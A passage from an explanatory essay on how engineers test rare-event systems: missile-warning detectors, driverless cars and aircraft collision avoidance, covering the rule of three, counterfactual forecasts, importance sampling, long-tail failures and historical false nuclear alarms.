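The bottom row gives a false-alarm rate of about one in a million. The top row should give recall, the number of attacks that raised an alarm divided by the number of attacks, but that is zero divided by zero. A detector that would catch every attack would have the same top row as one that would catch none. Precision is 0 of 5, or 0%, as it would be for any detector that had raised at least one alarm when there had been no attacks.

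Evaluation software can hide a lack of verified cases. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and Ribeiro de Faria, 2026) explains that these programs often replace zero divided by zero with 0 or 1 by default. If the default is 1, a test report on an attack detector would show perfect recall even with no verified attacks. The paper recommends giving no value for a class that has no verified cases.

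For launch detection, both rows have entries. Engineers can list the past year's missile tests and space launches and check whether the detector reported each one. The list has to come from a source other than the detector's own satellites, such as public announcements, the country's own tests or other sensors. Otherwise, any launch the satellites missed would be absent from the list, and recall would appear to be 100%, as it did for the bank that asked only its investigators. None of these launches was an attack, so the top row of the attack table stays empty even if the detector does well on launches.

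### The rule of three

The false-alarm rate is measurable in principle, but very low rates take a long time to demonstrate. Suppose a detector has run for n years without a false alarm. Its true rate may still be above zero, since it may simply have been lucky. If false alarms occur independently at a constant average rate of λ a year, the chance of having none in n years is:

P(no false alarms) = e^(−λn)

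To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the quiet record, set this chance to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05
λn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3.0
λ ≈ 3/n

If a system runs for n years without a false alarm, we can be 95% confident that its false alarm rate is below 3/n a year. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing no false alarms in that time would be less than 5%. After ten years without a false alarm, we can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3 a year, or roughly one every three years.

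The rule also works for misses. If a launch detector catches all of 200 launches, engineers can say with 95% confidence that it misses less than 1.5% (3 in 200) of similar launches.

In the base-rate example, the detector raises 0.00099 real alarms a year. For 90% of alarms to be real, it can raise at most one false alarm for every nine real ones, which is 0.00099/9, or 0.00011 a year. By the rule of three, it would take 3/0.00011, or about 27,000, years without a false alarm to show that the rate is this low.

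| Years without a false alarm | Upper limit on false alarms per year | Lowest share of alarms that could be real |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.3% |
| 60 | 0.05 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 25% |
| 27,000 | 0.00011 | 90% |

Missile warning systems have existed for a little over 60 years. Even if one had run unchanged throughout without a false alarm, its record could guarantee only that about 2% of its alarms would be real. The record would also have to start again whenever engineers replaced the software, since the new version could have new faults. A single false alarm would raise the required time from about 27,000 years to about 43,000.

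The last column also depends on the example's 99% recall, which the attack table has no data to support. If the detector caught only half of all attacks, there would be half as many real alarms, and the quiet record would have to be about twice as long.

### Can testing shorten the wait?

Engineers can replay recorded sensor data through a new program, covering years of peacetime in days. This helps them find faults early and compare several programs on the same data. But a 20-year archive replayed without a false alarm can show only that the false-alarm rate is below 0.15 a year, the same as 20 quiet years of live operation would. Replaying the archive again adds no evidence, because the second run is not independent of the first.

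The recordings also have to be separate from the program's training data, because a program trained on the same 20 years has learned not to raise an alarm on them. A replay tests only the parts of the system that process the data after the point where it was recorded. It would not have revealed the faulty chip that caused the false warning of June 1980 unless engineers had replayed the data through that chip.

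Testing the parts separately could save much more time. Suppose the first sensor raises 0.53 false alarms a year, as in the base-rate example, and a second sensor has to confirm each one. To keep confirmed false alarms below 0.00011 a year, the second sensor can confirm at most about one in 4,800 of them. By the rule of three, engineers need about 14,300 checks without a false confirmation to show this. If the second sensor gives one reading a minute, they can collect that many in ten days.

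So ten days of readings appear to replace 27,000 years. The calculation assumes the second sensor is no more likely to be wrong when the first is wrong than at other times. It also treats each minute's reading as independent of the one before, though a fault or bad weather can last for hours. To test the first assumption directly, engineers would have to observe the second sensor during 14,300 false alarms from the first, which would take 27,000 years at 0.53 false alarms a year.

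Component tests therefore avoid the long wait by assuming that the two sensors' errors are independent. Engineers can support this assumption with physical reasons, such as that sunlit clouds return no radar echo, and by giving the sensors separate computers, software and power supplies. These are good reasons to expect few shared errors, but they don't establish that fewer than one false alarm in 4,800 has a shared cause. Two of the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 began with faults in computers that handled data from many sensors.

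### Forecasts that change what they predict

Ballistic missiles can't be recalled in flight, so unless missile defences intervene, a government's response to a launch warning can't change whether a missile lands. The outcome therefore shows whether the warning was right. But a government's response to a forecast that an adversary is about to attack could change whether the attack happens, so the outcome can't test the forecast in the same way.

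Suppose a program forecasts that an attack is likely within a week. Leaders disperse their bombers, send submarines to sea and tell the adversary that they are ready. No attack comes. The forecast may have been false, or the adversary may have abandoned a planned attack when it lost the advantage of surprise. A false forecast could also seem correct, because an adversary with no plan to attack might see these preparations, conclude that it was about to be attacked, and strike first.

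| What the adversary would have done without the response | Effect of the response | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | A false warning |
| Attacked | Deterred the attack | A false warning |
| Attacked | None | A correct warning |
| Nothing | Provoked an attack | A correct warning |

The second and fourth rows of the record label the forecast incorrectly, and nothing in the record distinguishes them from the first and third. If engineers retrained the program on these labels, it would learn to ignore the signs of attacks that a timely response had prevented. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a general version of this problem, in which predictions both influence later outcomes and determine which ones are observed.

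A crisis in October 1973 shows how hard such cases are to settle. The Soviet Union threatened to send troops to the war in the Middle East, and the United States put its forces on a worldwide alert. No Soviet troops arrived, and historians still disagree about whether the alert stopped them. That threat was explicit, which made it far easier to interpret than signs of a secret plan for a nuclear strike.

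When a collision warning makes a pilot climb, engineers can often use the recorded flight paths to calculate how close the two aircraft would have come if the pilot had not climbed. No such calculation can show what a foreign leader would have decided in different circumstances.

Doctors sometimes face a gap in ground truth closer to the nuclear one. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) covers predictions of neurological recovery. If doctors withdraw life support because they expect no recovery, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. The researchers score predictions normally when a patient's outcome is certain, and otherwise ask experts to judge what would have happened. Intelligence agencies could ask experts to do the same after a crisis. But doctors can draw on similar patients who stayed on treatment,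 some of whom recovered, whereas no analyst has seen a nuclear attack go ahead.

An agency could also run a forecasting program silently, as hospitals did with their sepsis scores, withholding the forecasts from leaders so that they couldn't affect the response. In calm periods, the agency could count every forecast of an attack as false. In a crisis, leaders would still respond to other evidence, and their response might prevent an attack, so the agency couldn't verify the forecasts that mattered most. An adversary's archives may settle a few of them decades later, if its leaders had decided whether to attack and someone recorded the decision.

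## Testing by scenarios and rare-event simulation

Developers of driverless cars know within minutes whether a drive ended in a crash, but fatal crashes are so rare that road tests could take decades to show how often they happen. Aircraft designers have even fewer collisions to count. Both groups therefore create dangerous situations on test tracks and in simulators. These methods look promising for missile warning because engineers can simulate nuclear attacks too. To turn simulated failures into a failure rate, however, engineers need the exposure distribution, which is how often each kind of situation occurs in real operation.

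### Hundreds of millions of miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The US road death rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, with miles in place of years, driverless cars would have to travel 3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles), or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher.

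A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to finish the test, and a single death would extend it. The result would be only an upper limit on the death rate. To measure the rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles can be enough to test the injury rate.

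Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish the safety of self-driving cars before they went on sale. A reply on a mailing list for safety engineers, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that their calculation considers only a car's mileage. Developers take many precautions when building such a car, so it is more realistic to ask how much the test miles add to the confidence they already had. That is a fair correction, but the developers' earlier confidence also needs supporting evidence.

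### What Waymo's miles can show

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed if there were no deaths. But those miles included fatal crashes. Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes a crash in San Francisco that killed one person and involved an empty Waymo and at least five other vehicles. In Arizona in 2025, a motorcyclist died after hitting a Waymo. The Waymo did not appear to be at fault in either crash, but the calculation counts deaths regardless of fault. With two deaths, the distance needed rises to about 580 million miles.

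At the 2013 rate, 271 million miles of human driving would produce about three deaths, so two deaths is unremarkable. The comparison is rough because the national rate includes freeways and country roads, and it counts each death once, even if several vehicles were in the crash. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. The table gives approximate crash counts, calculated from the reductions Waymo publishes. The last column is an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in the same areas.

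| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 |

Chance cannot explain differences this large, though errors in the estimate for human drivers could change their size. For example, many human drivers' crashes are never reported to the police, and Waymo corrects for this only in the last row.

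A study from outside Waymo reached a similar result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes an analysis of crash reports from several companies for 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then kept only the 22% of the remaining 736 crashes that they judged an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. They had 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. The reduction in all reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human one. The study relied on Waymo for the mileage, and it could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their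 mileage.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of their rates because mileage data is missing. It can therefore include every company that files federal reports, but the mix can be misleading on its own. Waymo has about half as many rear-end injury crashes per mile as human drivers, yet these make up nearly half of its injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. Their share is high because Waymo's rates for other types of crash are even further below those of human drivers.

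These results do not cover conditions in which the cars have barely driven. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and its cities get no appreciable snow. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, mainly because several had entered a construction closure. Waymo said the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Injury figures from city streets could not have revealed the problem.

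The software also keeps changing. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that older versions drove. Waymo says that safety researchers commonly pool different versions of a technology, and that it assesses each new release separately before using it on the road. At the human rate, a release that drove 20 million miles would be expected to have about four serious-injury crashes and only 0.2 deaths. If it had neither, that would be good evidence that it causes fewer serious injuries than human drivers, but almost no evidence about deaths.

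### From a description to a test case

Scenario-based testing starts from a list of situations that a car should handle. Engineers often describe each situation at three levels of detail, a scheme associated with the German research project PEGASUS. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "another car cuts in on a motorway". A logical scenario gives a range for each quantity, perhaps a gap of 5 to 50 metres and a speed of 30 to 130 km/h. A concrete scenario fixes every value, such as a gap of 12 metres and a speed of 40 km/h. Engineers can run only concrete scenarios in a simulator or on a track. If four quantities can each take 20 values, one logical scenario contains 160,000 concrete ones, so engineers usually have to choose which to run.

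The standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when every part works as designed. For example, a car's camera may fail to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. The standard divides scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers can test and fix the known hazards, but they have to search for unknown ones with varied simulations and long drives on real roads until they have reason to believe that the remaining risk is acceptable. Testing a list of scenarios is not enough, because the list cannot include hazards the developers don't know about.

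Scenarios already have a legal role in approving vehicles. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Countries that apply it require the manufacturer to show that, when another vehicle cuts in, the system avoids any collision that a competent and careful driver could avoid. The regulation specifies how quickly this imaginary driver perceives a risk, reacts and brakes. By those figures, a driver doing 60 km/h can avoid a crash when a car doing 40 km/h starts to cut in about 10 metres ahead. A system that crashes when the gap is 15 metres therefore fails, however rare such cut-ins are.

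Besides testing scenarios, authorities applying the UN rules audit the manufacturer's safety management, watch the system drive on public roads and require reports once the cars are in use. In early 2026 a UN working group completed draft rules for automated driving more generally, which also require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. The United States has no equivalent approval before sale, because manufacturers there certify their own vehicles against federal standards.

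Real accidents can supply concrete scenarios too. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. But because human drivers had all of these crashes, the collection includes none that only a computer would cause.

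### ACAS X and the encounters behind it

Aviation has gone further in linking simulated tests to real traffic. Airliners carry a system that tracks nearby aircraft by their transponders and issues a command to climb or descend if a collision threatens. The established version, TCAS II, follows rules that engineers wrote by hand and revised over decades. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a table that a computer calculated to minimise expected harm. The US Federal Aviation Administration has funded the development of ACAS X since 2008, much of it at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. American and European standards bodies published the standard for the airliner version in 2018.

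The designers had so few collisions to learn from that they used a broader category, the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Even these are rare, but radars record enormous numbers of ordinary flights. Lincoln Laboratory took nine months of data from more than 100 American radars, found pairs of aircraft that had passed fairly close to each other, and built an encounter model from their tracks.

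An encounter model is a set of probabilities for how an encounter starts, including the altitude, the speeds and the angle between the two paths, and for how each aircraft's turn, climb and speed may change from one second to the next. A computer can draw values from these probabilities to create millions of encounters that never happened but resemble recorded traffic. The method assumes that a near collision is usually an unlucky combination of ordinary manoeuvres, which is reasonable when the pilots are trying not to collide. For example, one aircraft levels off late while another climbs a little too fast. The radars have recorded each of those manoeuvres many times, even if never together.

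The computer calculates the table by dynamic programming, working backwards from the moment when the aircraft are closest. For each combination of height difference, climb rates and current command, it finds the command with the lowest expected penalty one second before that moment. It then uses those results to find the best command two seconds before, and so on.

Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points and a command to the pilots carries a penalty of 5. If the chance of a near collision is 2% without a command and 0.2% with one, the expected penalty is 20 points without a command and 2 + 5, or 7, with one, so the system should issue it. If the chances are 0.5% and 0.05%, the expected penalties are 5 and 5.5, so the system should wait. The real calculation also includes the option of issuing a command a second later, and penalties for reversing one.

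Lincoln Laboratory calculated the table from a simplified model of how aircraft move. It then tested the table on encounters from the fuller model, adjusted the penalties and recalculated it. Testers ran each simulated encounter with and without the system and compared the number of near collisions. If a set of encounters produces 1,000 near collisions without the system and 50 with it, the risk ratio is 50/1,000, or 5%. The 50 must include any that the system caused by sending an aircraft into another's path. In these simulations, ACAS X produced fewer near collisions and fewer unnecessary alerts than TCAS.

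A risk ratio depends on the mix of encounters as well as the system. Suppose a system fails to prevent 2% of near collisions when both aircraft fly steadily, but 30% when one turns suddenly. If steady flight accounts for 90% of the near collisions that would happen without the system, the overall ratio is 4.8%. If it accounts for half, the same system's ratio is 16%. Adjusting the system's penalties on the same encounter model risks fitting the system to that model's errors, so the developers also replayed recordings of real TCAS alerts and ran flight tests.

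The ratio also excludes situations in which the system is designed not to issue commands. TCAS does not issue climb or descend commands close to the ground, where descending would be dangerous. The airliner in the 2025 collision near Washington was too low for these commands, so its crew received a warning about traffic but no command to avoid it.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Drawing encounters at random is a slow way to find the failures of a good system. In 2015 Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues described a faster method, adaptive stress testing, and tried it on a prototype of ACAS X. A search program controls everything that varies in the simulation, such as sensor errors, the pilot's response time and the other aircraft's movements. Its score rises as it brings the aircraft closer together, with a large bonus for a near collision, and falls with each unlikely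 event it uses.

The penalty for unlikely events keeps the search realistic, since almost any system will fail if both pilots do something absurd. Suppose one route to a near collision requires a slow response, which has a 1 in 100 chance, and a sudden turn, which has a 1 in 50 chance. If these are independent, the route has a 1 in 5,000 chance. A second route requires five independent sensor errors, each with a 1 in 10 chance, so its chance is 1 in 100,000. The search should rank the first route higher. To compare long sequences, the program adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves.

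Lee and colleagues used a tree search, which Go-playing programs also use. It tries sequences of events and spends more time on those that have scored well. The method needs no knowledge of how the system works internally, so it can test a neural network as easily as a lookup table. It found near collisions in the prototype, which engineers could examine and try to prevent. A later version looked for encounters in which one system fails and another succeeds, so engineers could see where ACAS X did worse than TCAS despite being better on average.

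The search produces a list of failures, but no failure rate. If it finds nothing, the system may be safe, or the search may have missed its failures. If the simulator is accurate, any failure the search finds is a real weakness of the system, even if the probabilities used to rank it are wrong.

### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling uses a similar trick to estimate a rate. Engineers make dangerous situations more frequent in the simulation than in reality, then count each failure for less to compensate. Let P(x) be the probability of situation x in real operation and Q(x) its probability in the test. If the engineers draw N situations from Q, they estimate the failure probability as:

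estimated failure probability = (1/N) × the sum of P(x)/Q(x) over all runs that fail

Suppose a car fails whenever another vehicle cuts in with less than a certain gap, and never otherwise. In real traffic this happens in one drive in a million. Plain simulation copies real traffic, so a million runs produce one failure on average and could easily produce none or three. The relative error of the estimated failure probability is about 1/√(Np), where N is the number of runs and p is the true probability. Getting the relative error down to 10% therefore takes 100 million runs.

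If the test instead includes the dangerous cut-in half the time, each failure has a weight of one in a million divided by one half, or 0.000002. If 50 of 100 runs fail, the estimate is 50 × 0.000002 / 100, or one in a million. The relative error is 1/√N, so 100 runs are enough for 10%, a millionth of the runs otherwise needed for the same precision.

No real project gets such a saving, because designing the ideal test requires knowing in advance exactly where the failures are and how probable they are. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) approaches the ideal test in stages. A simulator placed a self-driving program among other cars on a highway and measured danger by how close in time the program came to a collision. The computer ran a batch of drives, took the most dangerous few per cent and changed the test to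 make similar drives more common. It then repeated the process with a stricter definition of danger. This produced between 2 and 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation, which is a useful gain but far less than a factor of a million.

The method gets harder to use as situations get more complicated. Suppose a test makes each of 30 independent events twice as likely as in reality. A run with all 30 then has a weight of about one in a billion, while other runs have far larger weights, so a few runs can determine the estimate. Liu and Feng warn that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why most of these tests cover short stretches of driving with few other road users.

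Importance sampling can also miss a type of failure while appearing precise. If half of a car's failures come from other vehicles cutting in and half from low sun, sampling that finds only the cut-in failures may estimate the failure rate at half its true value. The calculated error could still be only 1%, because the runs give similar results. Adding some plain simulation runs helps only if there are enough of them to produce some low-sun failures.

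### When the exposure distribution is wrong

The weight P(x)/Q(x) includes P(x), the real probability of each situation. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their result is meaningful only to the extent that the distribution P can be estimated. They estimated it by using US government videos of highway traffic to train programs that imitated human drivers.

If the dangerous cut-in happens in one drive in 100,000, ten times as often as the engineers believe, the weight on every failure is ten times too small. More runs reduce the statistical error but do not correct the weights.

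| Simulated runs | Estimated failure probability | Statistical error | True failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |

Plain simulation has the same fault. If the simulator produces dangerous cut-ins a tenth as often as real traffic, it will also produce a tenth as many of the resulting failures. Importance sampling only makes the dependence on P(x) easier to see, because the engineer has to write P(x) down.

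In driving and aviation, people can use new traffic data to correct wrong estimates of how often a situation occurs. A company can count cut-ins on the road, and researchers can compare another year of radar-recorded flights with the encounter model. Each year of traffic adds data, but the estimates are least reliable for the rarest situations, where records are scarcest and failures tend to occur. They also go out of date, for example when small drones start to share the airspace.

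### Simulating an attack without knowing its odds

Some tests of an attack detector don't need an exposure distribution. If the detector misses a simulated launch from a submarine, engineers can find out why and fix the fault, even if nobody knows how likely such a launch is. They could use adaptive stress testing to look for the smallest change in cloud, timing or sensor noise that makes the detector miss a launch. A government could also copy the UN approach and reject any detector that fails a scenario on a fixed list.

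The detector's overall miss rate is the average of its miss rates for each kind of attack, weighted by each kind's share of all attacks. Engineers can estimate the individual miss rates in a simulator, if they trust it, but they have no records from which to estimate the shares, which are the exposure distribution for attacks. The table shows invented miss rates for three kinds of attack and the shares that three analysts might assign to each kind.

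| Kind of attack | Missed in simulation | Analyst A's share | Analyst B's share | Analyst C's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of missiles from silos | 0.1% | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| A few missiles from a nearby submarine | 5% | 9% | 30% | 20% |
| Missiles launched after a strike on the satellites | 60% | 1% | 20% | 70% |
| Overall miss rate | | 1.1% | 14% | 43% |

All three analysts use the same simulations, and more runs would not make their answers agree. A cautious planner could ignore the shares and assume the worst figure, 60%. That would be an upper limit only if the list included every kind of attack and the simulator were accurate for each.

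An encounter model for attacks would not solve this. Aviation's model can recombine ordinary manoeuvres because pilots collide by accident. An attack results from a decision, and peacetime launches do not show how often a government would choose one plan over another. War games can produce plans that engineers had not considered, but how often players choose a plan does not show how often real attackers would. Operating a missile-warning system will also not reveal many of the unknown hazards that developers look for under ISO 21448. Road driving keeps exposing new hazards, but missile warning in peacetime can expose only those that cause false alarms or appear during test launches.

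For launch detection, engineers know how often some viewing conditions occur. Weather records show how often cloud covers a missile field, and orbits determine the angle from which a satellite views it. Using this information and recorded test launches, engineers could estimate how often the detector would miss a single missile of a known type launched at a random time. If an enemy might wait for thick cloud, engineers should use the miss rate for thick cloud.

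These methods are much better suited to estimating false alarms, because satellites have recorded the peacetime background for decades. A replay tests a detector only on the years in the archive, but a model fitted to the archive could generate combinations of sun angle, cloud, fire and sensor noise that never occurred in those years. The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 came from such a combination, an alignment of sunlight, high cloud and a satellite's position. Importance sampling could make near-alignments common in the simulation, then weight the resulting alarms by how often such alignments would occur, as estimated from the records.

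Engineers could partly check such a model by lowering the detector's threshold until it raises about one false alarm a week, which would give roughly 1,000 alarms in a 20-year archive. If the model, fitted to other years, correctly predicts the number and causes of these alarms, engineers have more reason to trust it at the real threshold, where alarms are too rare to count. This is still an extrapolation, and it applies only to causes that the model includes. A model of clouds and sunlight would not have predicted the false alarms caused by a simulated attack that entered the live system in 1979 or by a faulty chip in 1980. It would also describe the sky in peacetime rather than during a crisis.

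## Long-tail failures and near misses

Engineers can simulate only the situations they think of, and on the road there are too many to list. Developers of driverless cars use the term "long tail" for the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Aviation safety analysts look for such situations by studying near misses, which are events that could have become accidents but did not. In missile warning, the near misses are false warnings of attack.

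### Ten thousand kinds of situation

Liu and Feng point out that people discuss the long tail without a clear definition, usually meaning a seemingly endless supply of unlikely but dangerous situations. This is different from class imbalance, though the two are easily confused. Suppose a company has recordings of 10,000 crashes among billions of ordinary miles. If all the crashes happened in the same way, the data would be badly imbalanced, but a program would have plenty of examples to learn from. If every crash happened in a different way, the imbalance would be the same, but the program would have only one example of each kind. Giving crashes more weight in training could help in the first case, but it would help much less in the second, and not at all with kinds of crashes that nobody has recorded yet.

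Now suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual situation, and a car meets each of them once in 100 million miles on average. The rate for all of them together is:

10,000 × (1 / 100,000,000) = 1 / 10,000

Each kind of event is rare, but a car meets one kind or another every 10,000 miles, which is less than the average American drives in a year. A developer who dismissed each kind as too rare would ignore events that, taken together, most cars meet every year.

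A fleet encounters the remaining kinds slowly as it drives more miles. If they turn up independently, the chance that the fleet has never encountered a particular kind after M miles is e^(−M/100,000,000). The third row of the table uses the distance Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026.

| Miles driven by the fleet | Kinds it has never met | Average distance to the next new kind |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 9,048 | 11,000 miles |
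| 100 million | 3,679 | 27,000 miles |
| 271 million | 665 | 150,000 miles |
| 1 billion | Probably none | 220 million miles |

On real roads, new kinds of situation would keep appearing for longer, because some occur once in ten billion miles rather than once in 100 million. Developers also don't know how many kinds there are, but they can estimate how often new ones will appear using a method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the distance driven. After 100 million miles, the fleet in the example would have met about 3,679 kinds exactly once, which gives one new kind every 27,000 miles, as in the table.

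The same estimate works for false warnings. The four American threat assessment conferences of 1979 and early 1980 had four different causes: a falling rocket body, simulated data in the live system, a Soviet training launch and a faulty chip. Four causes seen once each in eighteen months suggests 2.7 new causes a year, which equals the total rate of such conferences. On that estimate, repairing the cause of the last serious false warning would have done almost nothing to prevent the next. Four cases are too few for a firm figure, and the estimate also depends on how finely the causes are sorted. If the simulated data and the chip both count as "computer faults", it falls to 1.3 a year.

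### Three failures on the road

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found no sensor failure. It reported that the automated driving system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. Braking only as hard as Uber's limits allowed, the car would have needed a little over 40 metres to stop.

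The system classified Herzberg first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It used these classes to predict her path, assuming that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally continue along it and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Whenever the class changed, the system also stopped using its record of her earlier positions. It tracked her until the crash but never correctly predicted that she would walk into the car's path.

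The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the investigators' finding that the design lacked "a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

Another design choice removed the last chance to brake. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard, because Uber feared false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid the pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften a collision. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking and relied on the human operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone.

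Pedestrians, bicycles and roads without crossings are all ordinary. The unforeseen problem was that the software kept changing the object's class, which affected its prediction of the object's path. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is good evidence that the fix works for that crash, but weak evidence that it would work for other unusual objects.

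In the second case, in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over with her pinned underneath (Fortune, 2024), dragging her 20 feet.

Moving out of traffic is sensible after many collisions. An engineering review by Exponent found that the car also had a location error and failed to recognise that it was already in the kerbside lane. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera from the impact until the final stop. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the software detected her legs briefly but did not classify or track her. The designers had apparently not foreseen a collision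 after which moving out of traffic would be dangerous. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars, and Krisher (2023) reports that the new software would keep them stationary in similar cases.

In the third case, the designers had foreseen the situation but not its scale. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and by the company's account they passed through more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up. Some cars stood still in traffic while they waited, and Waymo suspended its service.

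Ordinary driving would not have exposed this problem. Suppose, for illustration, that 800 cars each need one minute of a remote worker's time every ten hours. On average, fewer than two workers are busy. If all 800 cars need that minute within the same ten minutes, the company needs 80 workers. Waymo could have collected any number of miles in which lights failed one at a time without learning what would happen when they failed together. Satellites that all run the same learned program could likewise make the same mistake at once when an unusual scene comes into view.

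### Four false warnings

On 5 October 1960, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, an American radar network, reported missiles coming from Siberia, with a stated likelihood of 99.9%. Ahuja (2013), in *Man and Machine*, quotes the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's account of why the senior officer present doubted the report. The display should have marked the areas under attack and counted down the minutes to impact, but it did neither. The system had been operating for only four days. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York, which made a Soviet attack unlikely.

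The radar in Greenland had picked up echoes from the Moon as it rose over Norway. Engineers had designed the radar for objects up to 3,000 miles away, and an echo from that distance returns in about 0.03 seconds. An echo from the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds. The radar sent many more pulses in that time, so it could match the echo to a later pulse and calculate a far shorter distance.

The faulty chip of 1980 caused its first false warning on 3 June. Direct sensor data and disagreement between the displays at different command posts helped officers dismiss it within minutes. Engineers were still looking for the cause when the false warning recurred three days later. The recurrence helped them trace the fault to the chip, which cost less than a dollar.

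On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system reported one missile and then four more. Petrov thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and the ground radars had not confirmed any. He reported a malfunction within minutes, but told the BBC thirty years later that he became sure only after 23 minutes had passed and nothing had happened.

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It was bigger than earlier rockets from the site, and on Russian radar it looked like a missile fired from an American submarine. Norway had notified the Russian foreign ministry weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Historians disagree about how seriously his officers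 took the warning.

| Date | Cause | What exposed the error | Time before officers dismissed the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1960 | Radar echo from the Moon | Blank displays, a four-day-old system, Khrushchev's visit | Minutes, though the exact time is uncertain |
| June 1980 | Faulty chip | Direct sensor data, conflicting displays | Minutes |
| September 1983 | Sunlight on high cloud | Too few missiles, no radar confirmation | Minutes to doubt it, 23 to be sure |
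| January 1995 | Research rocket | A flight path away from Russia | About 8 minutes after launch, by most accounts |

The times for 1983 and 1995 rest largely on what participants said later, so they are approximate.

### Would a trained classifier have done better?

A classifier could probably have learned to ignore the Moon. Moonrise happens almost every day, and it surprised the designers only because they had overlooked it and the system was so new. A few months of recordings would have given a program many examples of lunar echoes, all labelled negative. But the system was four days old and had no such recordings, and once engineers knew about the problem, they could fix it with a hand-written rule and a table of the Moon's position.

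The 1983 false alarm, caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds, is harder to judge. The satellites had recorded plenty of sunlight and cloud, but few scenes with that exact alignment. A program trained on those recordings might have learned to distinguish a missile's plume from a reflection by its movement and changes in brightness. Or it might have given the reflection a high score, since the reflection looked enough like a launch to trigger the existing software. Nobody can determine which without the original recordings.

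A better classifier would not have helped in 1980, because the error arose after the sensors had reported their data. Ordinary error checking was more promising. For example, the computer receiving a message could have compared its missile count with the sensors' count.

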